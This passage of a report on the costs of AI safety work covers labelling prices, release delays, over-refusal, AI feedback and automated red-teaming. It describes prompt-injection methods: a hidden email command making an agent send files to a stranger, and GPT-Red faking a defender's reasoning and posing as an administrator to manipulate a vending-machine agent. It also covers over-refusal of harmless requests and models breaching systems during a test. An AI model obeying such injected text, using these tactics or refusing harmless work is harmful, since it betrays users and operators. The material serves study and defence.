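| $90 an hour | 5 minutes | $7.50 | $11.25 |
| $400 an hour | 15 minutes | $100 | $150 |

Median pay was $15 an hour in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey and $90 an hour in job-board listings for red-teaming and safety work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering a civil rights lawyer $400 an hour.

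Developers buy comparisons in bulk. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on post-training, puts a typical contract with several batches at about $500,000. At $5 to $20 each, that buys between 25,000 and 100,000 comparisons. The developer throws out much of the first batches, because it and the vendor are still working out what they want. If the developer discards two of six equal batches priced at $10 per comparison, each comparison it keeps costs $15.

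Some labelling contracts barely improve the model. Lambert's *Futures of the data foundry business model*, published on Interconnects, describes how the AI company Hugging Face bought preference data over six weeks. Its team hoped to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week, but it wasn't ready to make good use of the data, and the model's test scores barely changed. The team had to keep collecting comparisons, using answers from models it had little confidence in, because the labellers' time was already booked. Vendors schedule popular fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Lambert thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on such datasets and accept this as a cost of doing business.

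According to the same article, some vendors discount the first batches to attract customers, and others failed to deliver until the buyer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which raises costs across the industry because other developers have to pay for similar comparisons.

The estimated cost of Meta's Llama 2 comparisons depends heavily on the unit price. All 1.4 million would have cost between $420,000 and $940,000 at the blog post's prices, and between $7 million and $28 million at Lambert's. In another Interconnects article, Lambert estimates that Meta probably spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data. He based this partly on the Llama 2 figures and partly on rumour, so it isn't an independent check. The $7 million to $28 million range still seems more likely, because Meta's labellers had to write the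 requests as well as compare the answers, and Lambert has bought this kind of data himself.

### A year's spending

Mercor's accounts give a rough idea of the market. They show revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, of which 91%, or about $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. These customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

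The bigger numbers in the news are usually annualised, which means a recent month's figure has been multiplied by twelve. Lazarus (2026) reported in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that Mercor had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue. The company took in less than a third of that in the first half of the year. Annualised figures help show where a fast-growing company is heading, but they don't measure what developers have already spent.

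Companies also buy comparisons outside training, to find out which model people prefer. Arena, the company behind the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within roughly eight months of starting to sell A/B tests to businesses, according to Lambert. The money spent on these tests also pays for preference labels, though not necessarily for making a model safer.

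Spending figures for a single developer are harder to find. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions an OpenAI forecast of $500 million for a year's training data, which may include all kinds of data, not only human judgements. The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on model training in 2026. The two forecasts may cover different years, but if they are roughly comparable, data comes to less than 2% of the training budget.

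Chinese developers spend less each, at least with American vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies, an average of about $83 million each. This excludes anything they buy in China.

Company filings don't settle what the work costs. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) takes that figure, for the first half of 2026, from the filing and compares it with revenue of $16.286 billion, but gives no separate figure for human data. Mercor's sales to all its foundation-model customers over the same six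 months equalled about 6% of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense. Much of that expense presumably went on running models for customers, and Mercor has several large competitors, so the comparison only indicates the scale.

### Whether human data costs more than computing

The best-known estimate is from *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, in which Zhu and Kang calculated that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models in 2024. For labelling, they added up the estimated revenue of vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For computing, they used published estimates of the cost of training models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. They found that labelling costs had grown 88-fold since 2023, while computing costs had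 grown 1.3-fold.

The ratio depends on what counts as computing. Zhu and Kang say they counted only the marginal cost of the final training runs, which leaves out earlier experiments and the building of data centres. But vendors' revenue includes payment for the equivalent of those experiments, namely trial batches, discarded labels, and data for models that nobody released. The estimate therefore compares nearly a whole year's data bill with a small part of the computing bill.

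Counting more of the computing would probably reverse the result. Epoch AI, a research group, cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024. Scale AI, one of the largest labelling vendors, took in about $870 million from all its customers that year, less than a third as much.

The 88-fold growth is even less reliable as a description of the market. If vendors' total revenue in 2024 was $2 billion, for instance, growth on that scale would put their 2023 revenue at only $23 million, hardly more than Lambert's estimate of what Meta alone spent on preference data. Zhu and Kang attribute most of the growth to Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annualised revenue faster than any company before it. They did not expect such rates to continue, and Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was only 70% higher than a year earlier.

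Zhu and Kang also worked through two smaller projects:

- MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing for reinforcement learning on some 140,000 examples. At $100 an example, people would have charged $14 million to produce them, or 28 times the computing cost.
- SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, needed $360 of computing and 600 examples. At the same price, the examples would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much.

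The $100 is an assumption, and Zhu and Kang point out that their conclusion still holds if the true figure is a tenth of that. But these are estimates of what human data would have cost. MiniMax did not publish its data costs, and a developer can also get examples from another model. The cases do show that human data could easily be the largest expense for a small team with a modest computing budget, while the same data is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing.

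### How much of the money goes on safety

No developer appears to publish what share of its human-data spending goes to safety, so estimates of total spending set only a very loose upper limit on the cost of harmlessness data.

Most of the money seems to go toward making models more capable. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's chief executive writes that AI developers "want models that do economically valuable work". He was announcing that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and had good reason to describe what his customers pay for. Mercor had also bought Deeptune, which designs simulated workplaces where a model can practise tasks and learn from the results. Zhu and Kang likewise attribute the demand for data to the growth of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which has little to do with teaching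 a model what to refuse.

The Chinese market has moved in the same direction. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人Pro, describes vendors that used to label images and text and now sell tasks, practice environments and automatic checkers. A record of how one user behaved in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of someone carrying out a task at work for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). When the founder of a profitable app asked an acquaintance at the AI company DeepSeek for technical advice, the acquaintance told him to give up on products and sell his data instead.

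Buyers in China have also started to test the data they pay for. They train a model with and without a vendor's data, compare the results, and blacklist vendors whose data is poor. This is sensible, but it could put harmlessness data at a disadvantage. If the comparison uses capability tests, data that teaches a model to decline dangerous requests will seem to have had no benefit, or even to have made the model worse.

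Even when they measure capability, such checks are only as reliable as their tests. 硅星人Pro notes that OpenAI stopped using the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified after finding serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it reviewed.

Investors may not press for the missing figure either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety because it wants to look like a normal company. That is his interpretation, but a company about to sell shares does have a reason not to draw attention to spending that brings in no obvious revenue.

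### Red-teaming

Crowdworkers' pay made up about a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming exercise. The share is probably different when experts do the work, but red-teamers of any kind need engineers to give them access, run the software and repair what they break.

Finding one successful attack is often cheap. AISI's experts took a little over seven hours to break one of the best-defended sets of biological safeguards. At $135 an hour (the $90 median plus a vendor's share), that work would cost about $950. The expense comes from broad coverage. Doing the same seven hours of work on ten kinds of harm, in five languages, on four successive versions of a model would take 1,400 hours and cost $189,000, and retesting every repair could double that.

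Computing costs rise as models take on longer tasks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that tests of hacking skill are becoming too expensive for some outside testers, because bigger tests use far more computing. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and each is run ten times at $50 of computing per run. One round costs $50,000. If the next test's tasks are ten times as long, a round may cost $500,000. More money doesn't always help, because testers often share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage limits.

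Realistic materials can cost more than the people. A company asked EquiStamp, which tests AI models for others, to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws, known as zero-days. Published flaws are a poor test because a model may have read about them in training. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, told Axios that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about zero-days on the exploit market. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

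Buying 20 of these vulnerabilities for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million, as much as two to four typical labelling contracts, before anyone ran the test. The tester would also have to buy a replacement for each vulnerability that became public, because the software's maker can then repair it and later models can learn about it.

One leading AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. The company would then not have to buy vulnerabilities, but it would shift the risk to whoever runs the software that the model attacks. The week before Axios published its article, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test.

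### Computing and tools for training

Training on preference labels also takes computing, usually over several rounds. Interconnects estimates that Tülu 3, a post-training project at the non-profit research institute Ai2, cost more than $1 million, although Ai2 bought no human data for it. For models that reason at length before answering, post-training can take 40% or more of the total computing.

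Only part of this should be counted as a cost of safety. A developer needs most of the same equipment and software to make the model helpful, so harmlessness data adds only the computing for the extra examples. Safety training is therefore cheaper for a developer that already does a lot of post-training. One that sells a finished open-weight model as it is would first have to pay for the whole set-up. As Lambert says, even simple preference data is of little use without a sound training process.

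### What a week's delay could cost

A developer also loses money if labelling or red-teaming holds up a release. Nobody publishes this cost, but a hypothetical calculation gives an idea of its size. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which is about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise revenue by 10% as soon as it came out, each week of delay would cost about $130 million in sales.

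| Revenue the new model would add | One day's delay | One week | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.9 million | $13 million | $78 million |
| 5% | $9 million | $65 million | $390 million |
| 10% | $19 million | $130 million | $780 million |

If the new model adds 10%, a typical $500,000 labelling contract costs as much as 40 minutes of delay. Even a $50 million safety programme would cost less than three days of delay.

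These sums are probably too high. They are lost sales rather than lost profit, and a company that sells less also spends less on running its models. If those savings equalled half the lost sales, a week's delay would cost $65 million. Some customers would also buy a week later. The 10% figure is a guess, which may be reasonable for a major new model but not for a small update.

They may be too low in other respects. If a rival releases a better model during the delay, some customers may leave and not come back. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's growth of about 45% over the quarter as disappointing by the company's own standards, and partly blames a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others. This is only one commentator's explanation, but it fits the idea that revenue depends on having the better model at the time.

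Labellers deliver their comparisons while training goes on, and AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards over roughly three months before GPT-5 came out, so most of that work need not have delayed a release. The delay comes from work that can't start until the model is finished, such as a last round of attacks on the final version. Problems found at that stage add further delay because they have to be fixed and the model retested.

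Some outside testers told Axios that they now get far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. This is what one would expect if delaying a release costs developers far more than testing does, though they might have other reasons, including secrecy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, is among those who question whether outsiders should test mainly just before a release. He argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing, before any customer uses it. Testing earlier would also leave less to do in the final days, though it can't fully replace a check on the finished model.

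### Lost usefulness

The alignment tax is the usefulness a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended. In principle it is easy to measure. The developer trains two versions of a model from the same starting point, one only to be helpful and the other also to be safe, and gives both the same tests. If the helpful-only version scores 80% on a test and the safe one scores 78%, the tax on that test is two percentage points. If the safe version scores higher, the tax is negative.

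Early results were mixed. Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for InstructGPT's losses on standard language tests, and they removed most of those losses by changing the training. Bai and colleagues found that training for both helpfulness and harmlessness made small models clearly worse on a range of tests, while larger models generally did as well or better. This suggests that larger models can learn good behaviour without losing other abilities, but the models of 2022 were much weaker than today's.

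More recent evidence is also mixed. The 2026 persuasion experiments improved both a model's conduct and its persuasiveness, though the gain in persuasiveness didn't come from the safer rewards alone. AISI found only a weak link between models' science scores and their resistance to attack. If strong safeguards greatly reduced scientific ability, the better-defended models should have scored noticeably lower. However, the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways.

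A developer that judged its models only by the A/B test of OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update would have counted the removal of flattery as a loss, though few people would say that the flattering model, which OpenAI withdrew, was more useful. Whether preference labelling and red-teaming make a model worse, and by how much, depends on what the developer measures and over what period.

Capability tests mostly miss over-refusal, because they seldom contain harmless requests that look dangerous. Even a low rate of mistakes can affect many customers. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will refuse 99 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, a ratio of about one to ten. If the developer cuts the error rate on harmless requests to 0.01%, the model will refuse about as many harmless requests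 as harmful ones.

Unlike a delay, which costs money once, over-refusal costs money for as long as the model is on sale. If it reduced Anthropic's sales by 1%, the company would lose about $170 million a quarter. Developers can reduce this loss by paying for more and better labels, especially on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. A $500,000 labelling contract that saved 0.01% of Anthropic's sales would pay for itself in about a month.

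## How far AI can replace the people

A model can compare two answers for a cent or two, and it can write far more attacks than a team of people. Developers could therefore use models to spend less on labellers and red-teamers. How much of the work models can take over depends on whether their judgements are good enough to train on, and whether their attacks find the failures that people would have found.

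### Training on a model's judgements

AI feedback starts with people writing principles that describe what they want from an answer. One principle might be to choose the answer that would be less useful to a burglar. The developer gives a model a request, two answers and a principle, and asks which answer fits the principle better. The model's choice becomes a preference label. The developer then uses these labels to train a reward model or run DPO, just as it would use labels from people.

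The developer can also use the model's probability for an answer as the label. If the model gives A a probability of 80%, the label is 0.8 instead of a simple win for A. This affects training in the same way as 80% of labellers choosing A. However, the other 20% of labellers may include people who want another kind of answer, while the model's remaining 20% only reflects its own uncertainty.

Anthropic made the approach well known in 2022 with Constitutional AI. The method started with a model trained only to be helpful and a short list of written principles, the "constitution". The model answered harmful requests, many of them taken from the company's human red-teaming, then criticised and rewrote its answers according to the principles. Anthropic trained it on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one, and these choices replaced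 human harmlessness labels. People still provided the helpfulness labels. Anthropic reported that the resulting assistant was harmless without being evasive, because it explained its objections to a request.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which the company described in 2024, break one large judgement into several small ones. A model estimates how likely it is that each of a list of simple statements is true of an answer, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer is judgemental about the user". Each statement has a weight, and the weighted sum is added to the reward model's score:

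total score = *r*(*x*, *y*) + Σ *w*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ(*x*, *y*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that statement *i* is true of answer *y* to request *x*, and *w*ᵢ is the statement's weight. Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to a refusal that lectures the user and 1.0 to a plain one, and the statement "the answer is judgemental" has a weight of −0.5. If the grading model puts the probability of that statement at 0.9 for the lecture and 0.1 for the plain refusal, the totals are 0.75 and 0.95, so the plain refusal scores higher. A company that later wants a different tone can edit the rule, whereas with human labels it might have to collect a new set.

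In 2026 developers say they use both models and people. OpenAI has models grade answers against written rubrics in some of its safety training, but both it and Anthropic still pay people to judge answers. Neither company appears to publish what share of its labels comes from models, so outsiders can't tell how far models have replaced people.

### What the same money buys

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. In their synthetic examples, one model wrote the conversation and both answers, and another chose the better answer. They trained three small base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, giving helpful replies and summarising posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the comparisons with DPO.

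The estimate of $1.30 per human example is based on what Anthropic paid crowdworkers for its 2022 red-teaming. A synthetic example cost 1.0 cent for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarisation. The table shows roughly how many examples each budget would buy at those prices.

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
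| $400 | 307 | 39,000 | 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Nearly all the cost of the synthetic data came from judging. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost about $16, and judging them cost $1,053, because the model judged each pair 32 times and the researchers took the majority vote. They shuffled the order of the answers, since models tend to favour one position. Even so, a single judgement cost about 0.03 cents, so the price of one human example would buy more than 4,000 of them. The votes matched the majority about 92% of the time on helpfulness, but this shows only that the model is consistent, since all 32 votes would probably share any bias it has.

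Banerjee and colleagues measured success by win rate, the share of cases in which a third model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came with the first $200 to $400 spent, after which the win rate levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000, and a growing share of its answers broke off mid-sentence.

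Human data never beat synthetic data on budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, human comparisons from the HelpSteer3 dataset overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen, though not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data did worse than synthetic data at every budget. Qwen's win rate on summaries fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human examples, and recovered only after about 6,000 examples, which cost $7,800.

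Mixing the two sources didn't help either. The researchers spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human examples and the rest on synthetic ones. On average, no mixture beat the better source alone, and several did worse than both. Llama's win rate on summaries was 52–56% with a mixture, 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone.

The human data varied in quality. The SHP dataset infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, where a joke can outrank a useful answer. Training on it made all three models less helpful than they were before training. Training on HelpSteer3, whose labellers followed written guidelines, improved them steadily as the budget grew.

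The study tested only helpfulness and summarisation, so it provides little evidence about making a model safe. A model that labels ordinary advice well may still misjudge a rare and dangerous request. The models it used were also small, and a stronger generator or judge might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping.

Another weakness is that a model judged the results. To check its judgements, two of the researchers each judged 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the model 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other 60% of the time and with the model 78% and 66%. As far as such a small sample can show, the model was about as reliable as another person. But the training labels came from a different model, and the researchers did not check those against human judgements. If the two models favour similar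 answers, training on one model's labels will raise the other's scores even if users would notice no improvement.

The results on summaries may exaggerate the advantage of synthetic data for two further reasons. The judge's instructions put great weight on brevity and clean formatting, and models trained on human data wrote summaries more than twice as long on average. The human dataset also dates from 2020, so the summaries that the models learned to imitate were probably worse than those of a newer generator, regardless of whether people or an AI compared them.

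The price of $13,000 for 10,000 human examples, on the other hand, favours human labelling, because the same number would cost $50,000 to $200,000 at the $5 to $20 per comparison that Lambert reports. For a team with a few hundred dollars and an ordinary task, synthetic data is clearly the better place to start.

### Using people to guide the models

Banerjee and colleagues put human and synthetic data in the same training set. A developer can also use human labels to improve the models' labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), starting with 40 million preference pairs, mostly from published datasets, and keeping 26 million.

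The team worked through an initial pool of about a million preference pairs in eight rounds. People labelled some of the pairs under a strict protocol, and models labelled others. The team trained a reward model on the models' labels and tested it on the human ones. Where the reward model was wrong or unsure, the team looked for similar unchecked pairs and had models label those next, using comparable human-labelled pairs as examples.

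The system fetched more new pairs when the reward model had done worse. If the model gave the correct answer a probability *p* of 0.5 or less, the system fetched eight similar pairs. Otherwise it fetched 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, which is four pairs when *p* is 0.6 and one when *p* is 0.9. Most of the labelling therefore went to the kinds of comparison on which the reward model did worst. In the last stage, reward models and other models sorted tens of millions of further pairs without new human work.

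This guidance made a large difference. When the team added 12 million pairs without checking them, the reward model did no better than the original. In a single-round test, having models alone filter the data raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be chance, while having people filter it raised the score by 2.3 points. Showing the models similar human-labelled examples brought a gain of 0.9 points at almost no extra cost.

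Liu and colleagues also varied how people did the checking:

| What the labellers had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new human checking | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes from a model on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

People added very little when they only read two answers and picked one, but much more when they could look up facts and have a model run the code. Under the protocol, labellers could consult AI but were responsible for the final decision, unlike the contractors who secretly paste comparisons into a chatbot. The protocol also took more work per label, so the experiment doesn't show that cheap human comparisons are worth buying.

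These scores are for reward models, not for the assistants that a developer would train with them. Liu and colleagues also show that a higher score on one popular benchmark often doesn't mean higher scores on others. On one safety test, which measured how well models judge harmlessness, their main model scored 82.8% and GPT-4o 68.2%. They suggest that their judge models may have been too weak. If so, filtering by models alone could work better in 2026 than it did in 2025.

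The two studies are compatible if a careful human judgement is more useful for checking many model judgements than as one more training example. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test human data as a check, but they suggest that later work try small, targeted amounts of it.

### From attack generators to self-play

In automated red-teaming, a model writes the attacks, and usually another model decides which ones worked. The early systems, from around 2022, either prompted a model to produce attacks or trained it to pursue a narrow goal. They could produce thousands of test questions, but many were similar. OpenAI observed in 2024 that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work.

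Researchers have tried to make automated attacks more varied. According to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), an attack generator by Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues covered a wider range of inputs than other automated methods. It drew toxic replies from a chatbot that human experts had already fitted with safeguards. In other methods, the attacking model reads the target's reply and revises its attack, as a person would.

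A fixed attacker becomes less useful once the target has learned to resist it. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore improved an attacker and its target together over three rounds. By the end, the target was about as secure as GPT-4, and the attacker was much better at breaking advanced models.

Of the 15 red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. One argued that recognising harmful content often takes human thinking, because machines lack the emotional capacity to understand it.

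### GPT-Red

The largest published attempt to automate red-teaming is OpenAI's GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that override those of the user or the developer. For instance, someone might hide a command in an email so that an AI agent reading the inbox sends private files to a stranger.

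OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, meaning that the attacker and a group of defending models improved by playing against each other. Each round went roughly as follows:

1. The system chose a task, a defender, a place for the attack (such as one search result) and a goal for the attacker.
2. GPT-Red wrote an attack, tried it on the defender, revised it and submitted a final version.
3. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach. These earned nothing.
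4. The defender met the attack in the middle of its task and carried on.
5. GPT-Red earned a reward if its attack achieved the goal. The defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updated both models.

The defender also had to finish its task, so it couldn't do well just by stopping whenever something looked suspicious. For jailbreaks, a rubric instead measured how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red was trained to raise that score and the defender to lower it. A defender could keep the score low by refusing everything, so a developer that trained a product this way would need to test separately for over-refusal.

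GPT-Red could also have earned rewards for attacks that didn't really succeed. For example, if an attacker supplies dangerous text and asks for a translation, the answer looks harmful but contains no information the attacker didn't already have. OpenAI rejected such attacks, along with any that didn't resemble a plausible conversation.

Here too, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack in early experiments with one defender. When it faced many defenders with different weaknesses, it learned to examine each one and adapt. Its early attacks were crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it wrote text that imitated the defender's private reasoning and included a made-up company policy, so that the defender treated the attacker's plan as its own.

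OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Both attacked GPT-5.1. OpenAI ran GPT-Red on its own copy of the contest, and GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios.

Part of this lead came from being able to test attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack, and much better when it could test and revise. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

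GPT-Red can also break a system outside the laboratory. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, talking to customers and setting prices. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to cancel another customer's order, and to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents.

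OpenAI then used GPT-Red's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. The attacks that imitated a model's reasoning had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, where the attack is in the user's own message, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and attributes the improvement to better resistance rather than more refusals.

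Some of this improvement was to be expected, since GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same source. OpenAI therefore trained the model on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also tested the model on attacks on coding agents, which it had left out of training entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best of them. This is good evidence that the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but the model is not secure, because a sizeable share of the hardest attacks still succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the 2025 contest, although those attacks targeted older models.

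SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is poor at attacks that build up over several exchanges and limited in attacks that hide instructions in images. Its training included both kinds of attack, so practice alone hasn't fixed these weaknesses. OpenAI said human testers would continue to cover these gaps.

### From wages to computing

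Automation replaces wages with computing costs. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, and calls this the largest documented safety training run. It hasn't published the cost in dollars. It could have used the same computing power to make a product more capable, so the cost also includes whatever that improvement would have earned.

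A developer pays people for every attack, while most of the cost of a model trained to attack comes before its first use. Suppose training one costs $10 million and each attack then costs a cent. The model would become cheaper than Anthropic's crowdworkers, who cost $1.50 an attack, after about 6.7 million attacks. The crowdworkers made only 39,000. If the model replaced experts at $950 an attack, it would become cheaper after about 10,500.

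A developer that only wants to test a finished model may therefore still find people cheaper. Automation makes most sense for a developer that wants to train on the attacks, because training needs more attacks, and more varied ones, than human exercises can supply. An automated attacker trained on one model can also help with the next, although OpenAI expects to keep training stronger attackers as its models improve.

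AI feedback costs much less to start because a developer can rent an existing model to do the judging, which even a small team can afford. But only developers that already have the computing power can do a safety training run on the scale of GPT-Red.

### The work that remains

People still choose the rules, and small choices can change the result. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length, examples and definitions of harm. To test how much the wording matters, Feffer, Qian and colleagues adapted five real sets of instructions to three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life with an emphasis on making the poison ricin.

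This gave 45 versions. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five target models, making 22,500 attacks. The broadest and the most specific instructions produced more successful attacks than those in between, and short and long instructions did better than medium-length ones. Success rates were higher for instructions with examples and lower for those that explicitly defined the harm. The patterns held when the researchers used a leading model as attacker and target.

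An attacker can raise its success rate by repeating an easy attack, so a higher rate isn't always better. An explicit definition may still be worth having if it keeps the attacker on the harm that matters. But the experiment shows that two developers could run the same automated attacker on the same model and report different levels of safety because their staff wrote different instructions. Feffer and colleagues argue that developers should publish the instructions with the results.

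People also have to check the models that do the judging, though this takes far fewer people than labelling everything. With 50 comparisons, an agreement rate of 72% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Narrowing that to three points would take about 860 comparisons, or $8,600 at $10 each. The developer would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the judge, the rules or the kind of answer being judged. It would also need separate samples for rare and serious harms, because a judge could do well on average and still miss most of them.

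The checking can become harder as the rest of the work gets cheaper. Liu and colleagues' labellers were most useful when they had time and tools, and it takes an expert to judge whether an answer about a dangerous virus is accurate. A developer that automates the easy comparisons may end up with a smaller team of more expensive people.

Finding new kinds of harm is the hardest part of the work to automate. Majumdar and colleagues think that much of what is called AI red-teaming could be automated because it consists of structured tests for known problems. They say that true red-teaming needs "an alchemist mindset" that goes beyond technical methods. An automated attacker can search a large space of prompts for a known failure, but somebody must first define the failure so that the attacker can be rewarded for causing it. GPT-Red was rewarded in training for stealing data, getting models to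 break their instructions and eliciting harmful answers. It would have received no reward for discovering that a model flattered its users, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

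## What happened when the work was cut or skipped

Developers rarely announce that they have left out safety work, so the clearest evidence of its effect comes from their own experiments, in which they train the same model with and without it. Real cases show how much harm can follow, but they are harder to interpret because the companies usually changed several things at once.

### The same model with different amounts of safety data

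In one such experiment, Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 on the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. It then used its safety and helpfulness reward models to score each version's answers to a set of risky requests and a set of ordinary ones.

As Meta added more safety data, the average safety score rose and the worst answers gradually disappeared. The second change matters more, because a model that handles nearly every request well can still do serious harm with the few it gets wrong. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Meta suggests this was because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data, so a developer with less might see a bigger drop in helpfulness.

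Another of Meta's comparisons comes closer to isolating the effect of red-teaming. It used two versions of a model from midway through development. Only one had been trained, during reinforcement learning, on requests that labellers wrote to provoke unsafe answers. That version scored higher for safety and was no less helpful.

Both results depend on reward models that Meta trained on judgments from labellers following its guidelines. They show that safety data moved Llama 2 towards what Meta considered safe, but outsiders might have judged the answers differently. For example, a refusal to roast a user who wanted to be roasted would probably have scored well.

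Meta checked separately for over-refusal. When trained on all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. It refused a much larger share of 210 harmless requests that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as one for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". Both rates rose as Meta added safety data.

Lambert reports a price of $5 to $20 per comparison, so 100,000 safety examples would cost $500,000 to $2 million. A developer that skipped them would save that money, and its model would refuse somewhat fewer harmless requests, but this evidence suggests the model would otherwise be no more helpful. Example answers took even less work, since Meta stopped collecting them for safety after a few thousand because the model was already writing more detailed safe answers than the average labeller.

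Meta illustrates the change with two responses to a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version of the chatbot wrote a plea from a traveller who had lost everything in a robbery, while the latest version refused and explained why such emails are wrong. This is weak evidence for the effect of safety data, because the two versions were several rounds of training apart and differed in much more than that data.

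### Recent models without their safeguards

The same comparison has become more serious as models have become more capable. As it had with Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested whether the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its harmful manipulation scale. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and the targets were simulated people. The full Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

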